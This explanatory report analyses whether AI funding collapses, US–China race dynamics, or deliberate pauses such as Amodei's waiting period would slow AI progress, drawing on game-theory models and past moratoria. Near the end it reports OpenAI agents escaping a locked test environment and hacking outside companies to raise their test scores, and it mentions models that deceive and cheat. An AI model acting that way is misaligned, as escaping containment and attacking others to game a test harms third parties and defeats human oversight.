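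The spending cut would delay capabilities by 13 months if progress depended entirely on computing power, and by about half that if new methods supplied half the progress and the cut didn't slow their development. Assuming the cut wouldn't slow them is optimistic, because researchers use computing power to test new methods. If spending stayed halved for five years, the total computing power in use would fall almost three years behind, although its growth would probably have slowed by then even without the cut.

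A two-year funding cut could delay AI capabilities by about six to thirteen months, within the range of four to eighteen months that a six-year slump after 1987 might have caused. A cut does damage faster now because AI's funders pay for much of the growth in advanced chips, whereas other industries did so in the 1990s.

Todd points out that a cut in investment now might also take a couple of years to have an effect, because past investment has already determined much of the growth in computing power. By then, new advances might have brought investors back. A commenter had argued that less investment would slow AI, which would discourage further investment, but Todd's point persuaded them that this spiral was less likely.

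Epoch AI estimates that buying up to about $1 billion of chips takes around half a year, building a $3 billion data center takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. By its estimate, each tenfold increase in the scale of computing adds about a year. A short slump might therefore end before its effects appeared, because data centers already under construction would keep opening. But after a long slump in which companies had canceled new factories and power plants, money alone could not restore the old pace for several years.

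The same delays may slow growth without any crash. Epoch AI noted that if recent growth continued, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar stock of computing equipment by about 2030, but that longer construction times would postpone this to about 2035. It expected the slowdown to begin soon, because investors would want to see returns from one stage before paying for the next. Spending still doubled in 2026, so either investors have been bolder than Epoch AI expected or the delays have not yet slowed spending.

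Finished data centers would still be usable if the companies that built them went bankrupt. Suppose a company goes bankrupt after spending $30 billion on one, and its lenders sell the data center for $12 billion. The new owner can charge customers much less and still recover its costs, so computing power becomes cheaper for any AI developer that still has money. By contrast, Lisp machines had few uses besides running the software that customers were abandoning, so the assets of Symbolics, which made them, sold for very little.

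A data center's building and power connection would stay useful and hold their value longer than its computing equipment, and they take the most time to replace. The equipment accounts for about two-thirds of the cost, and the building and power supply for the rest, according to a Brookings Institution study described in Slashdot's *Just How Big is the AI Buildout* (2026). If performance per dollar doubles every two years, a four-year-old chip does a quarter of the work of a new one that costs the same. The old chip can still earn money as long as customers pay more than the cost of the electricity it uses.

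The people at failed start-ups would probably not scatter either. Huxiu counts 97 AI companies that have closed, been sold or gone public since 2023, and other companies bought or absorbed 70 percent of them. That share was between 60 and 83 percent in every period Huxiu examined. But the buyers are often the few large companies that are also paying for the data centers. If those companies cut back, engineers from failed start-ups would have fewer places to go, as young researchers did after 1987.

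## Would competition between companies and states cut a slowdown short?

Competition would probably shorten a slowdown that hit only some companies or one country, because rivals would hire the people, buy the machines and continue the work. It would have much less effect if companies and governments stopped believing that AI was worth the money. Fear of Japanese competition helped restart AI spending in the early 1980s, but it did not prevent the bust that followed.

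### The argument that nobody can stop

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that could replace human thinking in most kinds of work, and *superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds it. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a country months behind in AGI might never catch up. He concluded that a treaty on superintelligence would be "extremely unstable", because each side would be tempted to break it and would fear that the other was about to. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, quotes this argument and a later one by the writer Hunter Ash. Countries can build nuclear weapons without firing them, so they can deter each other, but Ash thinks that building a superintelligence amounts to using it, so a country that held back could not retaliate. On this view, holding back makes sense only if the chance of disaster is well above 50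 percent.

Both men were writing about treaties, but their reasoning also applies to a funding slump. If coming second is intolerable, governments will pay for AI when investors stop, and each company will keep spending as long as its competitors do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites an example that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, used to make this case. In September 2025, a month before campaigners called for a ban on developing superintelligence, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to develop it, with more than $53 billion of investment.

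### A race with two players

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a simple mathematical model in which two countries each choose between careful development and faster development that neglects safety. One of them will reach AGI first and receive the larger prize. A country that accelerates alone improves its chances of getting there first, but if either accelerates, both face a higher risk of accidents, misuse or war.

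They use letters for the payoffs, but numbers make the logic easier to follow. Suppose the winner's prize is worth 100, the loser still gains 20 from using the technology, and the shared danger lowers each country's payoff by 10. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. A country that accelerates alone wins three times in four. The table gives our country's average payoff first and the rival's second.

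| | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| We are careful | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| We accelerate | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

If the rival is careful, we get 70 by accelerating and 60 by being careful. If the rival accelerates, we get 50 by accelerating and 30 by being careful. So accelerating is better for us whatever the rival does, and the same goes for the rival. Both accelerate and get 50, although both would have got 60 by being careful. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

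Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning by 25 percentage points. The winner's payoff is 80 higher than the loser's, so the extra chance adds 20 to the country's expected payoff, more than the 10 it loses from the added danger. If the rival is already accelerating, the danger exists anyway, so a country that joins in gains the full 20.

### When restraint becomes stable

Changing either the danger or the prize can change the outcome.

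| Case | Both careful | Accelerate alone | Both accelerate | Careful alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 60 | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| Shared danger costs 30 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Winner's prize is worth 50 | 35 | 32.5 | 25 | 17.5 |

In the last two cases, a country does best by matching its rival, whether the rival is careful or accelerates. Either pattern can last, and both countries prefer the careful one, so the choice now depends on trust. With the danger set at 30, a country should hold back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) uses payoffs of 10 each for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 each if both race, and 0 for holding back alone. With those payoffs, a country should hold back if the chance that its rival will too is above one in nine.

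The worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be for joint restraint to be stable. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, restraint is stable once the chance of disaster exceeds 10 percent. Ash's 50 percent threshold is right only if disaster is no worse than winning is good. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the risk of AI takeover at 10 percent or more. But a commenter on the essay pointed out that leaders might value winning very highly if, for example, they expected superintelligence to save them from dying of old age.

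Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Their formulas imply that two evenly matched states can sustain a joint pause if each thinks a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. That threshold falls to 0.8 if the winner's advantage is 30 percent smaller, and doubling the uncertainty about who would win has about the same effect. If racing carries a 5 percent risk, the threshold rises to 2.9. At the original 15 percent risk, if both states put the ratio above 8.9, each would pause even if the other kept racing.

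Rivals find it harder to agree on a pause when one is ahead. If one state's lead gives it an 88 percent chance of winning, that state prefers a joint pause at any level of danger, but the state that is behind prefers one only if catastrophe is at least 3.6 times as bad as winning is good. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who fell behind in a simplified race took more risks. In that game, players also earned more when all of them raced than when all were careful, until the accumulated risk passed about 13 percent, so an agreement to be careful would have raised their earnings only above that level.

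Inspection also helps, by reducing the expected gain from cheating. Suppose that in the original example inspectors sometimes catch a country that secretly accelerates, early enough for its rival to accelerate too. A country that is caught gets 50 instead of 70. If the chance of being caught is more than one-half, cheating yields less on average than the 60 from joint restraint. Katzke and Futerman think inspection could work because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That looks doubtful now, since companies develop their most capable models in the same data centers that serve customers.

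Katzke and Futerman also describe a state that would race despite the danger. It sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it will build. Inspections could change that decision by lowering its estimate of the chance that China will build one to below 10 percent.

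Doubt about whether AGI is possible has no effect in the original example, because it reduces the expected danger as much as the expected prize. It starts to matter once racing costs money. Suppose accelerating costs each country 5, whether or not AGI turns out to be possible:

- **Above a 50 percent chance that AGI is possible:** each country accelerates whatever its rival does.
- **Between 25 and 50 percent:** each accelerates only if it expects its rival to.
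- **Below 25 percent:** neither accelerates, even if its rival does.

Rivalry therefore sustains funding only while both sides think the prize is likely enough. This condition applies to every version of the race, though the probability required depends entirely on the assumed costs.

These models show that a race is not inevitable, but they don't show how governments would behave. Nobody has measured the payoffs, and real governments answer to voters, companies and armies with different interests. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more countries would make a pause harder. Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Root (2026) also finds, in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, that accumulating risks could create conditions for cooperation.

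### Companies in a downturn

When an AI start-up fails, a larger company usually takes it over. Since 2024 large companies have often done this through *license-and-hire deals*, in which the buyer pays for a non-exclusive license to the start-up's technology and hires its founders and most important staff. The start-up continues to exist, so the deal avoids a merger review. Huxiu lists several examples.

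| Buyer | Start-up | Date | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Inflection | March 2024 | about $650 million |
| Google | Character.ai | August 2024 | about $2.7 billion |
| Google | Windsurf | 2025 | $2.4 billion |
| Nvidia | Enfabrica, Groq and Poolside | September 2025 to August 2026 | about $26.9 billion in total |

Character.ai filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026, and Disney offered $20 million for it, less than 1 percent of what Google had paid. By then its founders had been working for Google for two years. Among the AI companies that have closed or been sold, large companies have absorbed 19 of the 21 makers of generative AI applications and all six frontier-model laboratories.

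These deals show that skilled people can move quickly from weak firms to strong ones, but all of the deals took place during a boom. Nvidia, which spent the most, would be among the first to lose income if its customers bought fewer chips. The other buyers also depend on continued spending on AI. Rivals have good reason to hire a failed start-up's staff while demand is growing, but they may be laying off their own staff if demand falls.

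The funding downturn of 2022 and 2023 is the best recent test. Huxiu's most consistent finding is that money concentrates in fewer companies after a boom. For example, when funding for AI drug discovery recovered, Isomorphic Labs received 55 percent of it. But funding for frontier models was growing at the time, whereas in 1987 the whole market failed and a merger did not save Teknowledge.

In a moderate contraction, the strongest companies would probably carry on with fewer competitors, and most of the best engineers would keep working on AI. Total spending could still fall, because companies that merged would no longer need to train competing models. If customers or lenders lost faith in AI generally, the largest companies would probably all cut spending at once.

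### What the two governments are paying for

The US government has mostly left companies to pay for AI. The White House's July 2025 action plan stressed American leadership. A commission that advises Congress had recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI, but Katzke and Futerman judged at the end of 2024 that the idea had little influence on policy. In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon awarded contracts for military AI to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI.

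The government has also shown interest in owning part of the industry. *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (周, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has encouraged leading AI companies to discuss putting about 5 percent of their shares into a vehicle that the government would choose. This is a Chinese commentator's account, so it is weak evidence about American policy. The commentary also credits Bessent with promoting Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build computing power, but most of that money is not public because Stargate is a venture of OpenAI and its partners.

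China's government plans more of the investment itself. Wallstreetcn's *Insights into China's AI Development from Three Consecutive NDRC Press Conferences* (2026) reports that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the country's planning agency, expects about 4 trillion yuan of new investment in computing networks during the current five-year plan. By the end of June 2026, China had 2.8 times as much computing power for AI as a year earlier and had opened its first cluster of 100,000 domestically made AI chips.

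Much of this effort is meant to put AI to use. 第一财经's *国家发改委：健全“人工智能+”政策体系，细化落实重点行业实施方案* (2026), a Chinese business news report, describes the National Development and Reform Commission's "AI Plus" plans for manufacturing, energy, transport, medicine and dangerous work such as mining. The agency also promises state-led drives to master important technologies. Meanwhile, companies such as Moonshot AI and DeepSeek compete near the frontier with models that anyone can download and run. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, ranked fourth of 189 models in one set of independent tests.

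Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that China would gain from an American bust. American companies short of money would raise prices, lay off staff and turn to military contracts. Chinese companies, with more varied funding and cheaper models, could then win customers in developing countries, who would find it costly to switch later. The article assumed that language models were reaching a plateau, which has not happened. But a bust that began with lenders or shareholders would leave companies just as short of money, so the argument does not depend on a plateau.

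China would also have the researchers to carry on the work. Huxiu cites a Carnegie study of authors at a leading AI conference, which found that the share of top researchers working in China rose from 27 percent in 2022 to 41 percent in 2025, while the share working in the United States fell from 46 to 34 percent. An American bust could hurt China too, since it sells to the same world economy, but a slowdown in one country would not stop work in the other.

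### Could a government replace the companies' money?

The table compares the upper end of the five big American companies' spending plans for 2026 with some public programs, using an exchange rate of seven yuan to the dollar.

| Program | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Five American companies, 2026 | $828 billion | $828 billion |
| China's computing networks, 2026–2030 | about $570 billion | about $114 billion |
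| European Union fund for AI "gigafactories" | €20 billion | a single fund |
| DARPA's Strategic Computing, 1983–1993 | about $1 billion | about $0.1 billion |

The Chinese plan's average annual spending is about 14 percent of what the five companies intend to spend this year, and the state may not be paying for all of it. Even adjusted for inflation, the American program created in response to Japan cost about as much over ten years as the five companies now spend in a day or two.

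If the five companies halved their spending, a government would need about $414 billion a year to fill the gap. Huxiu puts the capital spending of the four largest at 2.44 percent of American GDP, so the gap would be well over 1 percent. Congress would have to find the money while a bust was reducing tax revenue. It would also face public resistance, since 63 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center in February 2026 that AI was advancing too quickly. In 1986 a law to reduce the deficit cut DARPA's computing budget, even though Washington was worried about Japan.

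A government that only wanted to stay ahead of a rival would not have to replace all the spending that companies cut. If the five companies halved their spending, they would still spend more than three times the yearly average of China's plan. This comparison leaves out spending by Chinese companies and differences in what the money buys, but it suggests that rivalry would lead Washington to protect a few laboratories and data centers long before it replaced the companies' whole budgets.

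### Evidence against inevitability

In November 2026 Chinese officials and the Communist Party's press publicly treated AI safety as a shared problem. 青原 (2026) warned in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay in the Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. The essay said that in an "intelligence explosion", a very rapid increase in AI's abilities, models might develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival.

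Two weeks earlier, Wang Ruomeng of the planning agency had promised at a briefing to speed up work on a comprehensive AI law and on safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. China still has no national law specifically on AI (财新网, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*, 2026). According to 周's *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (2026), the agency will also push developers to disclose risks and report incidents, and will support *regulatory sandboxes*, in which companies can test products under supervision. Wang also said that no country could solve AI safety alone and called for joint standards and warnings (新浪财经, *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对*, 2026).

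None of these statements calls for a slowdown. *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), a follow-up on *Qiushi*'s website, recommends keeping AI under human control and leaving room for innovation. It proposes starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable.

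The two governments have also begun to talk at the highest level. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that President Trump said on 20 November, after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, that they had agreed to do "some joint guardrails" for AI. Bessent said they agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. China's short record of the meeting adds little detail. The talks are evidence that rivals can discuss shared danger, but not yet that either would give up anything because of it.

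A state can also use export controls to slow its rival instead of speeding up itself. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, though in December 2025 Trump said that approved customers there could buy Nvidia's H200. A leader that holds its rival back has more room to be careful. But controls also make a laggard more anxious to catch up, and China has responded by building with its own chips. Chatham House says that smuggling weakens the controls. *Qiushi*'s essay argues that repeated controls have damaged trust and made joint risk assessment harder, so they can undermine the cooperation that would make restraint last.

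### Could belief in the prize fade again?

Rivalry with Japan helped bring public money back in the early 1980s, but by 1989 it no longer helped AI funding. In terms of the two-player example, belief had fallen below the level at which a rival's spending matters. This is only one episode, and the end of the Cold War was also weakening the military case for AI.

Belief in AI has much stronger support now. OpenAI's annualized revenue of about $50 billion is more than a thousand times the yearly savings that DEC claimed from its best-known expert systems. Governments also have reasons to want AI even without superintelligence. The *Qiushi* essay reports automated AI attacks on water and power systems in several cities in 2026, and Wang said that Chinese models had helped deal with an international security incident. A state that feared such attacks would keep paying for AI defenses after a stock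 market crash.

Today's spending assumes that AI income will keep growing very fast. Investors could stop believing this and might then refuse to pay for much larger models, even while customers kept using the existing ones. Competition over applications, which China's official plans emphasize, would give Washington little reason to replace the lost funding. But if a Chinese laboratory then pulled clearly ahead with a larger model, Western money could return quickly. An announcement from Tokyo was enough to alarm governments in 1981, and this time the rival would have a working system.

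## What do the funding collapses imply for a deliberate pause?

A voluntary pause would probably end sooner than an AI winter, because the people holding back would still want to continue and could still afford to. The funding collapses are much weaker evidence about a pause written into law, since none of them involved a rule that bound every funder. The best evidence about a legal pause comes from moratoria in biology and nuclear testing, some of which lasted months and others decades.

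### How a pause differs from a collapse

| Feature | Funding collapse | Deliberate pause |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Funders think the results do not justify the cost | Officials, scientists or companies think the work is too dangerous or too fast |
| What it withholds | Money, and with it jobs and new machines | Permission to do a particular kind of work |
| Who decides | Each funder separately | A government, the members of a treaty, a profession or a single company |
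| What it covers | Whatever the departing funders were paying for | Whatever the rule defines, often only the largest or newest systems |
| What ends it | Any one funder deciding to pay again | An expiry date, a repeal, a broken promise or a finding that the work is now safe |

The most important difference between the past funding collapses and a deliberate pause is their cause. A DARPA manager who turned down an expert-system proposal in 1988 did not expect the system to work. A company that holds back a frontier model today expects customers to buy it, and rivals can offer those customers an alternative, so the company gives up more by waiting as the technology improves.

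Past cuts that had little to do with disappointment offer a rough check on this reasoning. DARPA's AI spending recovered quickly from the deficit cuts of 1986, and private investment recovered quickly from the downturn of 2022 and 2023, whereas most of the cuts that followed disappointing results lasted eight years or more. But both of the quickly reversed cuts were fairly small, and ChatGPT did much to bring about the second recovery. DARPA also restored its AI budget within about three years of the 1987 cuts, even though its managers had been disappointed. The record therefore suggests, but does not establish, that a deliberate pause would be short.

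### Four proposals

In March 2023 an open letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, but did not explain how anyone would verify it. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if companies did not act quickly. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the letter, stressed in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that it was not asking for a halt to all AI research or to products already on the market.

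No company announced such a pause. That May, Google said it was training Gemini, its next large model, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, founded the AI company xAI the same year. Still, no company released a model clearly better than GPT-4 before the six months were up, so a pause that every company followed might have looked much the same from outside.

The next large campaign, a statement the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, called for an open-ended ban on developing superintelligence. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the ban would stay until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The Future of Life Institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures, including those of political opponents such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. Stuart Russell, a computer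 scientist who signed, said in The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed in July by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, requested American support for an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. The signatories wanted the option to slow down but did not ask anyone to use it yet. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. One OpenAI signatory, Leo Gao, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". In June, Anthropic had said that the world should have the option of a temporary pause, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development*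 (2026). In September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws went further. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on the companies to agree on a framework for slowing down immediately.

That month, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators working inside each company, joint limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. Competing companies would need legal protection from the government for some of this coordination, much as MCC's members needed it in 1984 to do research together.

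In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) argues that legislation should include risk assessments, testing by government or licensed auditors, evaluators inside the companies, powers to slow the most advanced work, and a speed limit on *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI models to build better AI models. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after finishing a significantly more capable model before using it to improve later models, and a government agency could make the wait much longer.

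Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build the technology first and because its benefits are large. But the waiting period is a narrow pause, since it temporarily halts one use of each new model.

None of the four proposals is law in the United States. President Trump met technology executives at the White House on 29 September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms they were offered as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves.

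### Would the proposals hold?

Past slowdowns lasted longest when they removed something that was hard to replace and no other sponsor or country filled the gap. The table applies those lessons to the proposals and also covers compute overhang.

| Proposal | Does it hold the scarce input? | Does it cover renamed and foreign work? | Does it deal with accumulated computing power? | Does it say when it ends? |
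|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 letter | Large training runs, but not chips or staff | All laboratories, but the limit was open to dispute | No | After at least six months |
| October 2025 statement | Only once somebody defines superintelligence | All countries in principle, with no enforcer | No | On two conditions, with no judge |
| July 2026 letter | Not yet | International by design | Not yet | It proposes no pause |
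| Amodei's plan | The newest models, as research tools | American companies first | Little accumulates, because training continues | After a fixed wait, which an agency can extend |

None of the proposals directly limits chips. Now that AI companies pay for much of the growth in advanced chips, a limit on chips or data centers would restrict an input that takes years to rebuild. It would also have a serious drawback, because the same machines serve ordinary customers.

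A rule also needs a clear boundary. Neural network researchers called their work pattern recognition because the name was accurate, but under a pause companies would have a financial reason to rename theirs. A company cannot be sure how powerful a model will be until training ends, so the 2023 limit would have been easy to dispute. The waiting period depends on which models count as significantly more capable. If an agency ignored gains of 5 percent, fifteen such upgrades would double a model's score without triggering the waiting period.

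A limit on computation would be easier to measure but would weaken over time. One very uncertain estimate, made before 2023, is that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition halved about every nine months. At that rate, a company that stayed under a fixed limit for three years could reach a level of performance that had originally required sixteen times as much computation.

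The conditions for lifting a pause can be as contentious as its boundary, or as the vague goals of DARPA's speech program. A condition such as "broad scientific consensus" leaves room for dispute about which scientists count and how many must agree, and whoever has the power to lift the ban would settle those questions.

### What a waiting period would buy

A waiting period delays research by less than its own length, because researchers keep using the previous model. Suppose a new model makes research 30 percent faster than the old one, and the company must wait 60 days before using it. In that time its researchers do 60 days' work instead of 78. With the new model, they can do the missing 18 days' work in about two weeks. Each waiting period therefore delays research by about two weeks, so a long delay would require waiting periods for many generations of models.

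The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a mathematical model of how AI speeds up AI research. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used this model to estimate how much a waiting period would postpone two milestones.

| Length of wait | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
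| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide ranges. For the longer wait, Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same mathematical model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Their agreement with Lifland is not independent confirmation, because both estimates come from the same mathematical model.

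In September, Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two to make AI safer. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a full year's delay would require waiting nearly six months after each new model, about twice the longest wait he suggested. The results for 14 and 60 days suggest that longer waits produce less delay per day of waiting, so even six months might not be enough.

### Small pauses already under way

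Anthropic has applied a weaker version of the plan to itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. *Pretraining* is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Anthropic said no incident prompted the delay. It moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models.

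Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", and Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that more than 100 people moved to safety work. But the AI Futures Project's model implies that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic kept doing research and postponed only one training run. Six weeks can still matter to a company whose competitors are releasing new products, and the security repairs are useful whatever happens to capabilities.

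Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on future ones, as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the wait hopelessly inadequate and supposes that only six more generations of models stand between the start of rapid self-improvement and extreme capabilities. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, more than twice the modeled delay of 37 days.

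The Straits Times suggests that investor pressure helps explain why Anthropic's wait is so much shorter than the one Amodei recommends for everyone. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors did not immediately punish this small step. But that was one morning in a volatile market, and investors might respond differently to a longer delay.

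OpenAI paused for a different reason. In July 2026 its AI agents escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a security test. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An accident can therefore stop a company that argues for speed, but OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 in November, four months after the breach.

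Governments and voters have tried narrower restrictions. In early December The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research after their models found weaknesses in codes. On 5 December the companies announced that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards, but they did not announce a pause. The request covered only one subject and two companies, and the agency had strong influence over both companies. If the request did not fully stop that research, one covering all frontier research would probably do no better without legal force.

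In the local votes of 3 November, CNBC counted 41 ballot measures on data centers in 10 states, and voters sided against the data centers in nearly all of them. Their complaints were mostly about electricity bills, water and pollution, so the measures are not an attempt to pause AI. Unlike most pause proposals, though, they restrict a physical input that takes one or two years to build, and a new laboratory could not avoid them by renaming its work. But a developer can build in the next county or another country, much as researchers looked for other sponsors after past funding cuts. The effect on total computing power will depend on how many places pass such rules.

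### What happened to earlier moratoria

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that moratoria on technologies tend either to end quickly or to become indefinite bans. He said that the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA (joining genes from different organisms), the 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research and a 2013 American restriction on genetic tests ended quickly. His examples of indefinite bans included those on above-ground nuclear tests, human cloning and editing genes that children inherit. He also cited the shutdown of German nuclear power stations, which the government had said would last three months.

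The details fit his division only partly.

| Moratorium | What stopped | How long it held | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | All American, British and Soviet tests | Less than three years | The Soviet Union resumed in 1961, and a 1963 treaty banned tests above ground |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Certain kinds of experiment, by voluntary agreement | About seven months | Scientists agreed on precautions, and federal guidelines came in 1976 |
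| German reactors, 2011 | The oldest power stations | Permanently | Parliament voted to close the rest, and the last shut in 2023 |
| Genetic tests, 2013 | One company's sales of health reports | About 15 months | Regulators approved its tests one by one |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014 | Federal money for certain virus experiments | Three years and two months | A review of each project, then a new suspension in 2025 |

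Recombinant DNA is the clearest case of a short pause. In July 1974, Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone two kinds of experiment. In February 1975, scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk. The biologists knew one another, wanted to continue, and could replace the pause with precautions that let them do so. Commercial competition was slight, since the first company built on the technique was not founded until 1976.

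*Gain-of-function* research alters organisms to give them new abilities. The 2014 pause applied to experiments that might make influenza and two coronaviruses more dangerous. It lasted three years and two months, which is a long time in AI. Less time passed between ChatGPT's release and the October 2025 superintelligence statement. The pause was closer to a funding collapse than to a ban, because the government withheld its own money and could only ask private sponsors to do the same. Officials later made exceptions for 10 of the 21 projects that had stopped. The 2013 restriction was even narrower, since it applied to one company's marketing and not to research.

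Barnett's nuclear example is better evidence for a different point, that a partial ban can redirect development instead of stopping it. The 1958 moratorium had no inspections, and it collapsed when the Soviet Union resumed testing. The 1963 treaty lasted, but it left out underground tests, which the two sides could not agree how to inspect. The United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after signing it. Governments gave up tests that others could easily detect and continued weapons development with underground ones. An AI treaty limited to very large training runs might similarly lead developers to move their effort into whatever the treaty left out.

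The moratoria that lasted also seem to have stopped things that people could do without. Germany had other sources of electricity, and few people wanted to clone human beings. By that standard AI looks more like recombinant DNA, because researchers and companies are eager to continue. But Barnett argued that a pause requiring proof of safety might last, because nobody can prove that a new AI system will not hide its intentions, and officials might therefore extend the pause by default. He put the chance of an indefinite legal restriction on advanced AI, lasting more than ten years, at between 10 and 50 percent.

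Either outcome is plausible, depending on who has to act. Companies eager to resume would push against a pause that expires unless somebody renews it, while official caution would help sustain one that continues until somebody certifies that AI is safe. The October 2025 statement calls for the second kind, so its pause would be more durable than the 2023 letter's if governments ever adopted it. Barnett chose his few cases to illustrate his point, so they cannot show which outcome is more common.

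### Would a pause backfire?

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that a pause would make a catastrophe more likely. She assumed a pause that governments might realistically adopt, which she thought would leave out some countries and let hardware keep improving. She expected it to cause harm in three ways.

- **Worse safety research.** *Alignment* research tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Researchers learn by testing an idea, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it, and a pause would limit them to weak models.
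- **A sudden jump afterwards.** Developers could use all the accumulated computing power at once, leaving little time to correct mistakes.
- **Flight.** Illegal laboratories, and companies in countries without a pause, would carry on with less concern for safety.

As evidence of the damage to safety research, she cited the period before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. Without capable models to study, researchers relied on theory and toy experiments, and she judged that most of the results had aged badly. She called that period a kind of pause, but money and talent were pouring into AI at the time, so the comparison shows only that safety research is hard without suitable models.

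Amodei largely agrees with her about 2023, and compares a pause then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks the argument now favors a pause, because current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, which makes them worth studying. Researchers would have plenty to study during a pause at today's level. Belrose's point still applies to failures that appear only in more capable systems, which nobody can observe until those systems exist.

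Her confidence also rested on how well alignment was going. Developers can read and adjust every connection in a neural network, which nobody can do to a child's brain, so she thought training would remove hidden bad intentions. People who replied objected that good behavior in training does not guarantee good behavior elsewhere. The July 2026 breach partly supports them, because OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies to improve their test scores. The breach is also the kind of evidence she said researchers need powerful models to obtain.

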